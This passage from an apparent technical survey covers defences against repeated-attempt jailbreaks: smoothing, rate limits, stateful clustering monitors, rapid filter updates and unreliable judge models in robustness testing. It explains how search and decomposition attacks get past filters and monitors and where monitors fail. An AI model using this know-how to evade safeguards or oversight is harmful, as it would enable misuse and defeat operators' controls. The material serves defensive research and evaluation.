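Copies that leave out the changed tokens are the same as before the attack, so the attacker can't influence them. This approach is sound, but the published certificate is invalid. The theorem requires the winning side's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof works only if the lead exceeds 2 − 2ρ. At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so one changed token appears in 70% of the copies. That is enough to change the result of any vote, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety against even a single change.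 Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report an average certified limit of more than 14 tokens. A valid certificate would require hiding at least half of each message, and what remained would often be hard for the model to understand.

### Protection, quality and cost

Lin and colleagues also tested the defences in practice. Their own method alters each copy and then repairs it, for example by correcting spelling or paraphrasing. If the model answers most of the repaired copies, it then answers the original message. The table shows their results on Vicuna. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines persuasion strategies, and the adaptive version of PAIR searched against the defended system directly.

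| Defence | Gradient search | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | – | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 60% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 12% | 37% | 19.3% |
| Alter and repair | 0% | 20% | 22% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both halved the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed. The test set contains precise demands, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case, which a few wrong characters can spoil. Robey and colleagues found a smaller loss on questions about everyday physical common sense, where altering 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. In Lin and colleagues' tests, repairing the altered copies recovered most of the lost quality, but a good repair also restores a fluent attack, and over a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo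 attacks still succeeded. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) had already proposed replacing character changes with ones that keep the meaning, for much the same reason.

Other recent tests confirm that the protection depends heavily on the attack. *SoK* (2026) compared nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found that their success rates against SmoothLLM ranged from 0% to 60%, with an average of 20%. The model refused 8% of harmless prompts chosen for their resemblance to harmful ones when it had no defence, 10% with SmoothLLM and 46.8% with erase-and-check, which checks fragments and so should do worst on prompts of this kind.

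*SecurityLingua* (2025) reported that attacks succeeded on average 7% of the time against models defended by SmoothLLM and 10% against those defended by erase-and-check, compared with 35% against undefended models. But attacks based on random search often got past SmoothLLM, although Robey and colleagues had found that it stopped nearly all of them. These attacks usually combine a fragile string with a long handwritten template, and the template may well keep working when a few characters change.

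Voting takes more computing time as the number of copies grows. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a reply took 0.7 seconds normally, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. Two copies may be enough against fragile strings. With one extra query per message, Robey and colleagues reduced the success of gradient search from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2 and from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna. Erase-and-check also required a lot of computation in the *SecurityLingua* tests, where it processed about 9,000 extra tokens per query.

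Robey and colleagues argue that most of the burden still falls on the attacker, because SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 copies of a message, a tiny fraction of the queries that gradient search takes to produce one string. Jain and colleagues likewise consider a defence valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs. But the operator must process extra copies of every message, including the harmless ones, while the attacker runs the search only once. With ten copies of each message, a service that receives a million messages a day would run its model nine million more times a day. It could avoid most of this by taking a vote only on messages that a fast filter flags as suspicious, but it would then miss any attack that the filter doesn't flag.

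## Detecting an attack across many attempts

All the defences so far judge one message or one exchange and keep no record of it, so they miss the pattern a search leaves across many messages. At a per-attempt success rate of 0.1%, an attacker fails 999 times on average before the first success, and most of the failed messages resemble one another. Any pupil might mistype "surprise party" once, but if Maya's school looked through its log, it would find hundreds of messages from one pupil, almost all of them spellings of the same question and nearly all blocked by the filter.

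### Limiting attempts

A rate limit caps the number of messages an account can send in a given time. At 50 messages a day, the 693 messages that give Maya an even chance would take her two weeks, and by then the party may already have happened. With 14 accounts, though, she could send them all in a day. A rate limit also restricts people who use the assistant heavily for harmless purposes, because it counts every message.

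Account suspension counts only failures. Suppose the operator closes an account after L failed attempts. The probability that the account gets at least one successful answer before it closes is

a = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

and an attacker who keeps opening new accounts needs 1/a of them on average, including the one that succeeds. If p is 0.001 and the limit is ten failures, an account succeeds with a probability of about 1%, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts. The table gives the average for other values.

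| Per-attempt success rate | Closed after 3 failures | Closed after 10 failures | Closed after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 34 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 334 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 3,334 | 1,000 | 100 |

As long as p·L is small, the attacker needs about 1/(p·L) accounts, so a filter that cuts p tenfold helps as much as a limit ten times as strict. When p is 10%, the limit is almost useless. Most accounts succeed before they reach ten failures, and even with a limit of three, the attacker needs fewer than four accounts on average.

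A weak filter also makes failures harder to count. The operator knows about a failure if the filter blocks the message, but may not notice one that ends in a confused or useless answer. If only half the failures are flagged, each account lasts about twice as long, and the attacker in the main example needs 50 accounts instead of 100.

The limit makes attempts more expensive without changing how many are needed, which still averages 1,000 when p is 0.1%. AISI paid about $330 for the 660,000 queries of its automated search against Anthropic's classifiers, or a twentieth of a cent per query. At that price, 1,000 attempts cost 50 cents. If every new account cost a dollar, 100 accounts would add $100. An operator can make an attack much more expensive by asking for a phone number or a payment card.

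Since p differs between requests, a limit on attempts works much better against some than others. In the earlier example with a Beta distribution, an attacker with one account and ten attempts succeeds on 41% of requests, and an attacker with 100 such accounts per request succeeds on 89%.

The operator also has to avoid banning innocent users. If the filter wrongly blocks one harmless message in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 messages a month gets about one false positive a month. With a lifetime limit of ten blocked messages, this person would lose the account after about ten months. If the count resets every month, the chance of reaching ten in a given month is about one in nine million. But some users get more false positives than others. The filter might block one message in ten from a pupil who is writing a long essay about political parties, and that pupil would lose access after about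 100 messages.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Counting blocked messages misses part of a guided search, because the attacker may also learn a lot from messages that pass. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) instead tried to protect image-recognition models by looking for similarity between queries. A guided search against such a model changes the picture only slightly at each step, so its queries are unusually similar.

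Their detector converts each picture x into a short list of numbers E(x), called an encoding, and stores it for a limited time. It then finds the k most similar pictures among the same user's recent queries and computes the average distance to them:

d(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

If d(x) is below a threshold, the operator treats the query as part of an attack and closes the account. Comparing pixels directly would be easy to get around, because rotating a picture slightly changes many of them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to produce the encodings by minimising

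‖eᵢ − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − e_n‖²)

In the first term, eᵢ and e_p encode two pictures that look alike, and training moves them closer together. In the second, eⱼ and e_n encode two pictures that look different, and training moves them apart until the distance between them is at least m.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of an ordinary collection of pictures would trigger it, and noted that a real service might need a lower rate. The operator can also wait for a random number of further queries before closing a flagged account, which makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query was detected. They measured the strength of the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would use up.

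Later systems extended the comparison to all users at once. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues write in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) that an adaptive attack eventually broke these image defences. Part of the difficulty is choosing the threshold. A detector that reacts only to nearly identical queries rarely flags innocent users, but it gives an adaptive attacker more room to vary the queries. To ease this trade-off, the detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also checks how the model's class probabilities change from one query to the next. On mixed sequences of harmless and malicious queries, this lowered the false-positive rate from 42% to 6% and raised the detection rate from 97% to 100%. A false-positive rate of 6% would still be far too high for closing accounts automatically.

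Researchers call these detectors stateful, because the decision on message x_t depends on a stored state S as well as on the message:

decision = C(x_t, S_{t−1}), followed by S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t)

Here C is the detector and U is the rule for updating the state.

Sabolić and colleagues explain why these attacks are harder to detect in text than in pictures. An attacker can reword a message freely, so the detector has to compare meanings. Harmless users also send language models many similar requests, whereas similar requests to picture classifiers came mainly from attackers. Thirty pupils at Maya's school with the same homework may ask nearly the same question on the same evening. The detector therefore has to judge whether a group of similar messages is harmful.

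### Monitoring all accounts together

An attacker with 100 accounts can send only a few suspicious messages from each, so the operator has to pool traffic from different accounts to detect the attack. AISI recommends this kind of monitoring, which it calls batch-level, because it thinks its automated search is hard to stop by improving classifiers that check one interaction at a time.

AISI ran the search on accounts that were exempt from suspension, and it says that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. If the filter had flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the developer had closed every account after ten flags, the search would have needed 33,000 accounts. At a dollar each, the accounts would have cost a hundred times as much as the queries. AISI's results therefore show what a search can do to a classifier when nobody intervenes. Anthropic and OpenAI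 developed specific countermeasures after AISI shared the results.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for pooled traffic. It handles each message as follows:

1. An ordinary filter gives the message a suspicion score.
2. The monitor encodes the message and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar messages from all accounts.
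3. The message joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough.
4. If the message is very suspicious, or its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious messages, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

Comparing a message with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier message. The language model reads only a small share of the messages, so about 99% of them had almost no added delay.

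Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for attackers who split a cyberattack into small tasks and spread them across accounts. With ten harmless conversations per harmful one, it detected 81% to 87% of attacks, at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. An ordinary monitor detected 75%, at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor detected 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and on a large service, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100.

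Six people then attacked the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same text under different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related messages accumulated across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation improved detection only up to a certain length.

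Sabolić and colleagues tested a similar monitor against search attacks, using 35 HarmBench requests. The attacker could see only whether the system blocked each message. Adding the monitor to an ordinary filter reduced the success rate from 77% to 0% for AISI's search and from 80% to 9% for PAIR. The monitor also stopped Best-of-N. Once the monitor judges a cluster harmful, it blocks every later message in that cluster, so the attacker gets the same reply each time and learns nothing from it.

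These success rates come from runs without any harmless traffic. In separate runs with real users' messages, the monitor blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones, ten times as many as the filter alone. Attacks that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to the monitor either succeeded almost every time or roughly doubled its false-positive rate. The monitor used general-purpose models without special training, however, so a developer could probably build a better one.

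### When each question looks harmless

An attacker can also divide a forbidden request into questions that are each acceptable. Maya might ask which rooms are free on Friday, which teachers are staying late and who has ordered food, then combine the answers. The filter may never block any of these questions, so the operator has to recognise that they are parts of one request.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this without any information about who sent each message. It uses one encoder trained to place the parts of a harmful task close together even when their topics differ. A second encoder, without this training, reduces false positives from people who only ask about related subjects. The system recognised more than 76% of harmful tasks while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless messages. Attacks adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time.

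Later that year, another team with the same lead author reached a more pessimistic result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Their harder test cases included harmless users who ask for exactly the same pieces of information as the attacker. The team assumed that the operator can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. The operator can still treat new accounts with more suspicion if harmless users mostly have long-standing accounts. But if they also arrive through new accounts, the operator can't block the attacker without blocking harmless users equally often.

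Even the favourable case requires an attacker who fixes the plan in advance and never retries. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved that an attacker who can retry and learn from blocks will almost certainly succeed eventually, at any fixed low rate of false positives. Their experiments allowed each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks.

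The proof is about questions that are acceptable on their own, so it doesn't rule out detecting random variation, in which every variant is a request for the forbidden answer. But it shows why accounts matter so much. Two of the remedies the paper suggests are to link accounts reliably to people and to make new identities costly, both of which make the attacker's hundred accounts harder to obtain.

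### Updating the filter after an attack

Monitoring also provides examples for training a filter. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer gains from seeing one successful example of an attack. They gave a language model one example of each of six attack strategies, and it wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy for other harmful requests. They then trained the filter on these attacks and on harmless messages, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

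The updated filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions of the strategies, which it had not seen, by a factor of more than 15. The generated examples accounted for much of the improvement. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% when they added the generated ones. Fixed rules in the form of text patterns written by a language model also worked well against the original strategies, but noticeably worse against the modified ones.

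Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the same method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. Training on examples generated from the earlier half reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

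Both tests used fixed collections of attacks, and nobody searched for a way past the updated filter. The reductions therefore show how well an update stops people who reuse or slightly modify a known attack, but someone who starts a new search may succeed more often.

Rapid response is most useful against a universal jailbreak that people share. Anthropic expected to make many corrections within one to ten days, and predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available for no more than about one day in every five to ten. Against Best-of-N, the update usually comes too late because the attacker has the answer before anyone studies the successful variant. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single answer could cause serious harm. But Anthropic expects that making a weapon would take dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the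 company time to act.

### Enforcement by developers

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for companies that build on its models, a company that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the company's access to the model. The delay gives the company time to find the user responsible, but a fast search could finish in that time.

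OpenAI can act sooner against individuals if the company using its service includes a user identifier with each request. Suppose the school's assistant ran on such a service and the party were a forbidden topic. With identifiers, the service could block only Maya for her messages instead of possibly cutting off the whole school. OpenAI reminds companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, since otherwise the block has little effect.

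OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that for ChatGPT, the company usually responds with a warning or a blocked reply and reserves bans for a very limited set of circumstances. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that for serious violations, the company may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones.

Anthropic combines its real-time classifiers with offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. These can use more computation because no user is waiting. The company also pays people who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets. When it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make developing one very expensive, and to detect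 and shut down successful attacks quickly.

### Open models, privacy and mistaken suspensions

Monitoring works only if the attacker's messages reach the operator. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a search on it without leaving a trace in a company's logs. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector can't catch an attack developed entirely on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that some of these attacks also work on the real target. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the attacker uses an unrestricted model and turns to a monitored one for help the first can't give, so the operator sees only part of the project.

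Operators also have to keep everyone's messages for some time, including those of innocent users. Chen and colleagues stored encodings instead of full pictures, partly to reduce the privacy risk. Anthropic required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this policy significantly harmed its relationship with them. A shorter period would protect users better but make it harder to detect an attacker who spreads a search over several months.

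Mistakes are more serious when the operator closes an account than when it blocks a message. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a customer complained that OpenAI had deactivated an account used only to summarise and sort job applications. This is only the customer's version, but such errors are likely on a service with many users, especially among security researchers and others whose ordinary work resembles an attack. OpenAI lets people appeal against bans, but according to its page for companies, it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so mistakenly blocking one may be hard to undo.

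## Measuring robustness when attackers can retry

To measure how well a filter or a monitor works, a developer has to run a search against it and count the successes. A test with 1,000 attempts per request produces far too many answers for people to read, so most testers use a judge model. More attempts then raise both the attacker's chance of success and the chance that the judge mislabels at least one answer.

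### How repetition magnifies judge error

Suppose the school deletes the party from the calendar, so that the assistant can't reveal it to anyone. A tester sends 1,000 variants of Maya's question, and a judge model checks the answers. Occasionally it makes an error, perhaps because an answer mentions the time and room of a staff meeting. If the judge counts a share e of the useless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, they add up in the same way as real successes. The probability that it reports at least one success in N attempts is

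1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly scored as a success, an attack that can't work has a 10% chance of at least one recorded success after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99.99% after 10,000.

The same judge would be good enough for testing a weak defence. If it recognises every real success, the share of its reported successes that are real is

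p / (p + (1 − p)·e)

This is 99% when p is 10% but only 9% when p is 0.01%, so measuring a better defence requires a more accurate judge.

Missing real successes distorts the measurement less. A judge that misses half of them at random halves p, so the tester needs twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate.

The result also depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose they all occur on one question in ten, so that e is 1% for those questions and zero for the rest. After 1,000 attempts, the judge will have reported a success on about 10% of the questions instead of 63%. A tester who knows only the judge's average accuracy therefore can't correct the result.

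A guided search can make the problem worse if the attacker uses the judge's score to choose the next variant, because the search then moves towards answers that the judge rates highly, whether or not they are useful. The judge is also a learned filter, and the search may find errors in the judge before it finds a weakness in the target model.

### What people found when they read the answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human readers, using 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The five attack methods were repeating the plain request, gradient search, gradient search guided by a judge's score, PAIR, and Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts. A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored the answers, and people read 6,642 of those it marked as harmful.

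The readers rated each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Hired labellers, who first had to pass a quiz, rated about two-thirds of the answers. The researchers checked 90 of these ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

Only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) So more than three-quarters of the first judge's reported successes were errors, even though the readers accepted partial compliance and didn't ask whether the instructions would work.

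Four other judges did little better than chance on these answers. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. It blames three kinds of change between the texts on which developers validate a judge and the texts it meets in a test:

- A change of attack. Some attacks produce distorted answers unlike the ones the judge has seen.
- A change of model. The judge that comes with HarmBench was right about 45% of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and about 58% of those from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge overall.
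- A change of data. Accuracy differed considerably between requests and between kinds of harm.

A different threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to answers that had already convinced one judge, a set mostly free of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The judges would be much more accurate on all the answers in a test. This selection probably also explains part of the gap between these results and those of earlier studies, which reported that judges agreed closely with people. But a search typically stops at an answer that has convinced a judge, so these answers determine its reported success rate.

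The researchers corrected each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of the judge's reported successes that were real. This lowered Best-of-N's rate the most. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

This correction is rough, because it assumes that the judge is equally precise on every request. It also treats each request as if the judge had marked only one answer as harmful. If the tester keeps going and collects k such answers, and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one is real is

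1 − (1 − precision)ᵏ

At a precision of 22%, the chance that at least one answer flagged as harmful is actually harmful is 53% for three flagged answers and 92% for ten. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. That helps less if the model keeps giving the same kind of harmless answer and the judge wrongly flags it every time.

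This does not overturn the high success rates that Hughes and colleagues reported for Best-of-N in 2024, because people had checked those successes. It casts more doubt on later results that rely on automated judges.

### Better judging

Human reviewers need to read only the answers that an automated judge flags as successful attacks. A test with 159 requests and 10,000 attempts at each produces up to 1.59 million answers, but a judge with an error rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag only about 1,600 of them, which is few enough for people to check. If reviewers reject a flagged answer, the search for that request should resume, because a later attempt may still succeed.

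Stricter criteria also reduce errors. The school's judge could check each answer against the correct time and room, and count it as a success only if it contains both. This is much more reliable than asking whether an answer "reveals something private", although it misses partial leaks.

The judge also needs the original request, but Ehghaghi and colleagues gave their judge the rewritten one. In one of their published examples, the attacking model turned a question about pirated downloads into one about sharing open-source software. The target model gave a harmless answer, and the judge counted it as a successful attack. Their success rates for rewriting may therefore be somewhat too high.

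Human reviewers can also disagree about the criteria. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of these models, says that outside testers reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows. In four of these cases, however, the testers had produced a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's answers with help from a weaker model. A reviewer with a different definition of success might have counted those four as breaks.

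Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured judges' accuracy on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. For three judges, accuracy fell from between 51% and 59% to between 17% and 30%. With independent errors, it would have stayed about the same. Franco's rule that a majority of judge models must agree may therefore let through more errors than it seems to.

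The researchers also propose testing with the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. That is still low, and the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. A test limited to such requests could also miss the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

The school can measure the judge's errors directly with a control run, which repeats the whole test with the party deleted from the calendar. Any success the judge reports in this run is an error. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate e is below 0.01%, the school would need about 30,000 useless answers, all judged correctly.

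A robustness result applies only to the judge used to measure it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions, so testers should publish both.

### Risk as a function of computation

Even with a perfect judge, an attack's success rate means little unless the number of attempts, N, is also reported, because the rate rises with N. The ranking of two attacks can also change with N, as it did for random spelling changes and ADV-LLM.

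Because attempts also differ greatly in how much computation they take, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot two quantities against each other as N increases:

- R(N), the risk, is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within N attempts. It is the same as ASR@N.
- C(N), the computational pressure, is the average number of computing operations the attack has used per request. It stops growing for a request once the attack succeeds.

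Processing a text with a model takes an estimated 2 × parameters × tokens operations, and the total includes the operations of the target model, the judge and any attacking model. Each curve is summarised by the smallest C(N) at which the risk reaches 50%, or infinity if it never does.

A second summary, average efficiency, is supposed to measure risk per operation. The published formula divides the area under the curve by the largest C(N), which gives the curve's average height. But the results are in risk per trillion operations, so the researchers presumably divided by the computation once more. The measure then depends strongly on how long the test runs, so the computation needed for 50% risk is easier to interpret.

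Counting the judge's computation greatly increases the total for attacks that otherwise need little computation. When the attacker tries known disguises on the smallest target model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, the judge accounts for well over 90% of the computation because it has 16 times as many parameters as the target and processes more text than the target generates. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer, as Maya can, wouldn't need the judge.

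One experiment followed Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, through its training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The table gives success rates after ten attempts per HarmBench request, and the computation, in trillions of operations, needed to reach 50% risk with known disguises.

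| Latest training stage | Gradient search | Rewriting by a language model | Known disguises | Computation for 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| Example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52 |
| Comparisons | 52% | 75% | 67% | 41 |
| Checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% | 26 |

The model was most robust after the first stage of training, and later stages removed some of that protection. A developer who tests only the finished model would miss this. Success rates are enough to show the pattern here, but measuring computation also lets us compare how much work different attacks need. On the finished model, gradient search needed about 504 trillion operations to reach 50% risk, roughly 20 times as many as attacks using known disguises.

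Extra safety training of another model, Qwen3-4B, lowered the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% and barely changed that of known disguises, but raised that of gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training prepared the model for attacks in natural language but not for the unusual strings that gradient search produces.

The curves for rewriting also crossed, with the extra training making the model more robust only when attackers used more computation. After this training, the computation needed to reach 50% risk with known disguises still varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment taking the most and cybercrime the least.

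The models ranked in almost the same order on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, although it shares some requests with HarmBench. But the experiments didn't adapt the attacks to any defence, and they allowed only ten attempts per request, so the curves can't show what happens after 1,000.

### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against the November 2025 model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt in every case had the same 4.7% chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%.

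Anthropic later switched to another Gray Swan benchmark because, as TechFeed reported, its models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old one. The new results go up to 15 attempts. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, they cover 37 scenarios and 1,804 fixed attacks. Gray Swan selected these attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models.

The card also reports a test in which an adaptive attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The table compares the two tests for models that reason before answering.

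| Model | Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Scenarios broken by adaptive attacker, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The probes look for injected instructions in the material the model reads. Anthropic switched them on only for the last column but kept its classifiers for dangerous topics active throughout. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. This happened in 23% of the runs with fixed attacks on Fable 5.1, so the results are for a combination of two models.

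Fable 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 against fixed attacks but worse against the adaptive attacker. The adaptive test covered only coding, where fixed attacks had succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts, so the narrower scope doesn't explain why the adaptive test was so much harder. The attacker's larger budget and its training on the scenarios probably both contributed.

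With the probes on, only 2.05% of the adaptive attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but the attacker broke 45% of the 40 scenarios. Either figure could be reported as "the success rate". If every attempt had had a 2.05% chance of success, the attacker would have broken 39 or 40 scenarios, so its successes were concentrated in the easier ones.

Models within a column can reasonably be compared because they faced the same attacks with the same budget and kinds of safeguards. Comparing models across cards is much riskier. TechFeed gave the attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts as 2.0% in the July card, but it was 4.8% in the September card. By then the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests allowed an older model to step in. Comparing July's figure for Opus 5 with September's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 would suggest that the newer model had halved the risk,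 but on the same attacks its rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's.

Comparisons with other developers' models are also less certain. After 15 attempts, fixed attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of these models, and between 24% and 53% of the time on most others. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested them through their public services, with whatever safeguards those services had. The gap is large, but it may partly reflect differences between the products rather than the models.

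Results for one task don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

The Fable 5.1 results are no longer the latest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after them and describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed an even newer card.

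### How much uncertainty remains

Estimates of very low success rates often depend on a few successful attacks. The fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.16%.

A measured success rate of zero is also uncertain. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these are a random sample of the scenarios an attacker might exploit, the attack could still work in up to 2.3% of all such scenarios, at 95% confidence.

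More attempts at the same scenarios don't make up for testing few scenarios. The adaptive attacker made 8,000 attempts on Fable 5.1, but on only 40 scenarios. It broke 18 of them, so the 95% range for the share of similar scenarios it could break runs from about 31% to 60%. The difference between Fable 5.1's 18 broken scenarios and Fable 5's 20 is too small to be strong evidence that Fable 5.1 is more robust.

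Testers also need to measure the effect on ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes requests the safeguards were right to stop, so it isn't a false-positive rate. To measure the false-positive rate, testers have to run known harmless requests through the system at the same threshold as in the attack test.

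### What a usable report includes

Suppose the school tests its filter on 200 questions about the party. Its report could contain these entries:

| Item | The school's entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Random spelling changes, drawn afresh for every attempt and not adapted to the filter |
| Feedback | The attacker could see blocks and answers but didn't use them to choose variants |
| Budget | 1,000 attempts per question, from an account that the school had exempted from suspension |
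| Judge | A named language model with published instructions; staff read every answer it flagged and resumed the search after each error |
| Result | The judge reported successes on 31 questions, and staff confirmed 12 of these, for an ASR@1,000 of 6% |
| Uncertainty | A 95% range of 3.5% to 10%, calculated from the 200 questions, not the 200,000 attempts |
| False positives | The filter blocked 14 of 2,000 harmless messages (0.7%) at the same threshold |

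The school should also publish the number of attempts and confirmed successes for each question. Other people could then work out the success rate for fewer attempts and estimate it for more. They could also see whether the attack succeeded on the 12 confirmed questions after a few attempts or only after hundreds.
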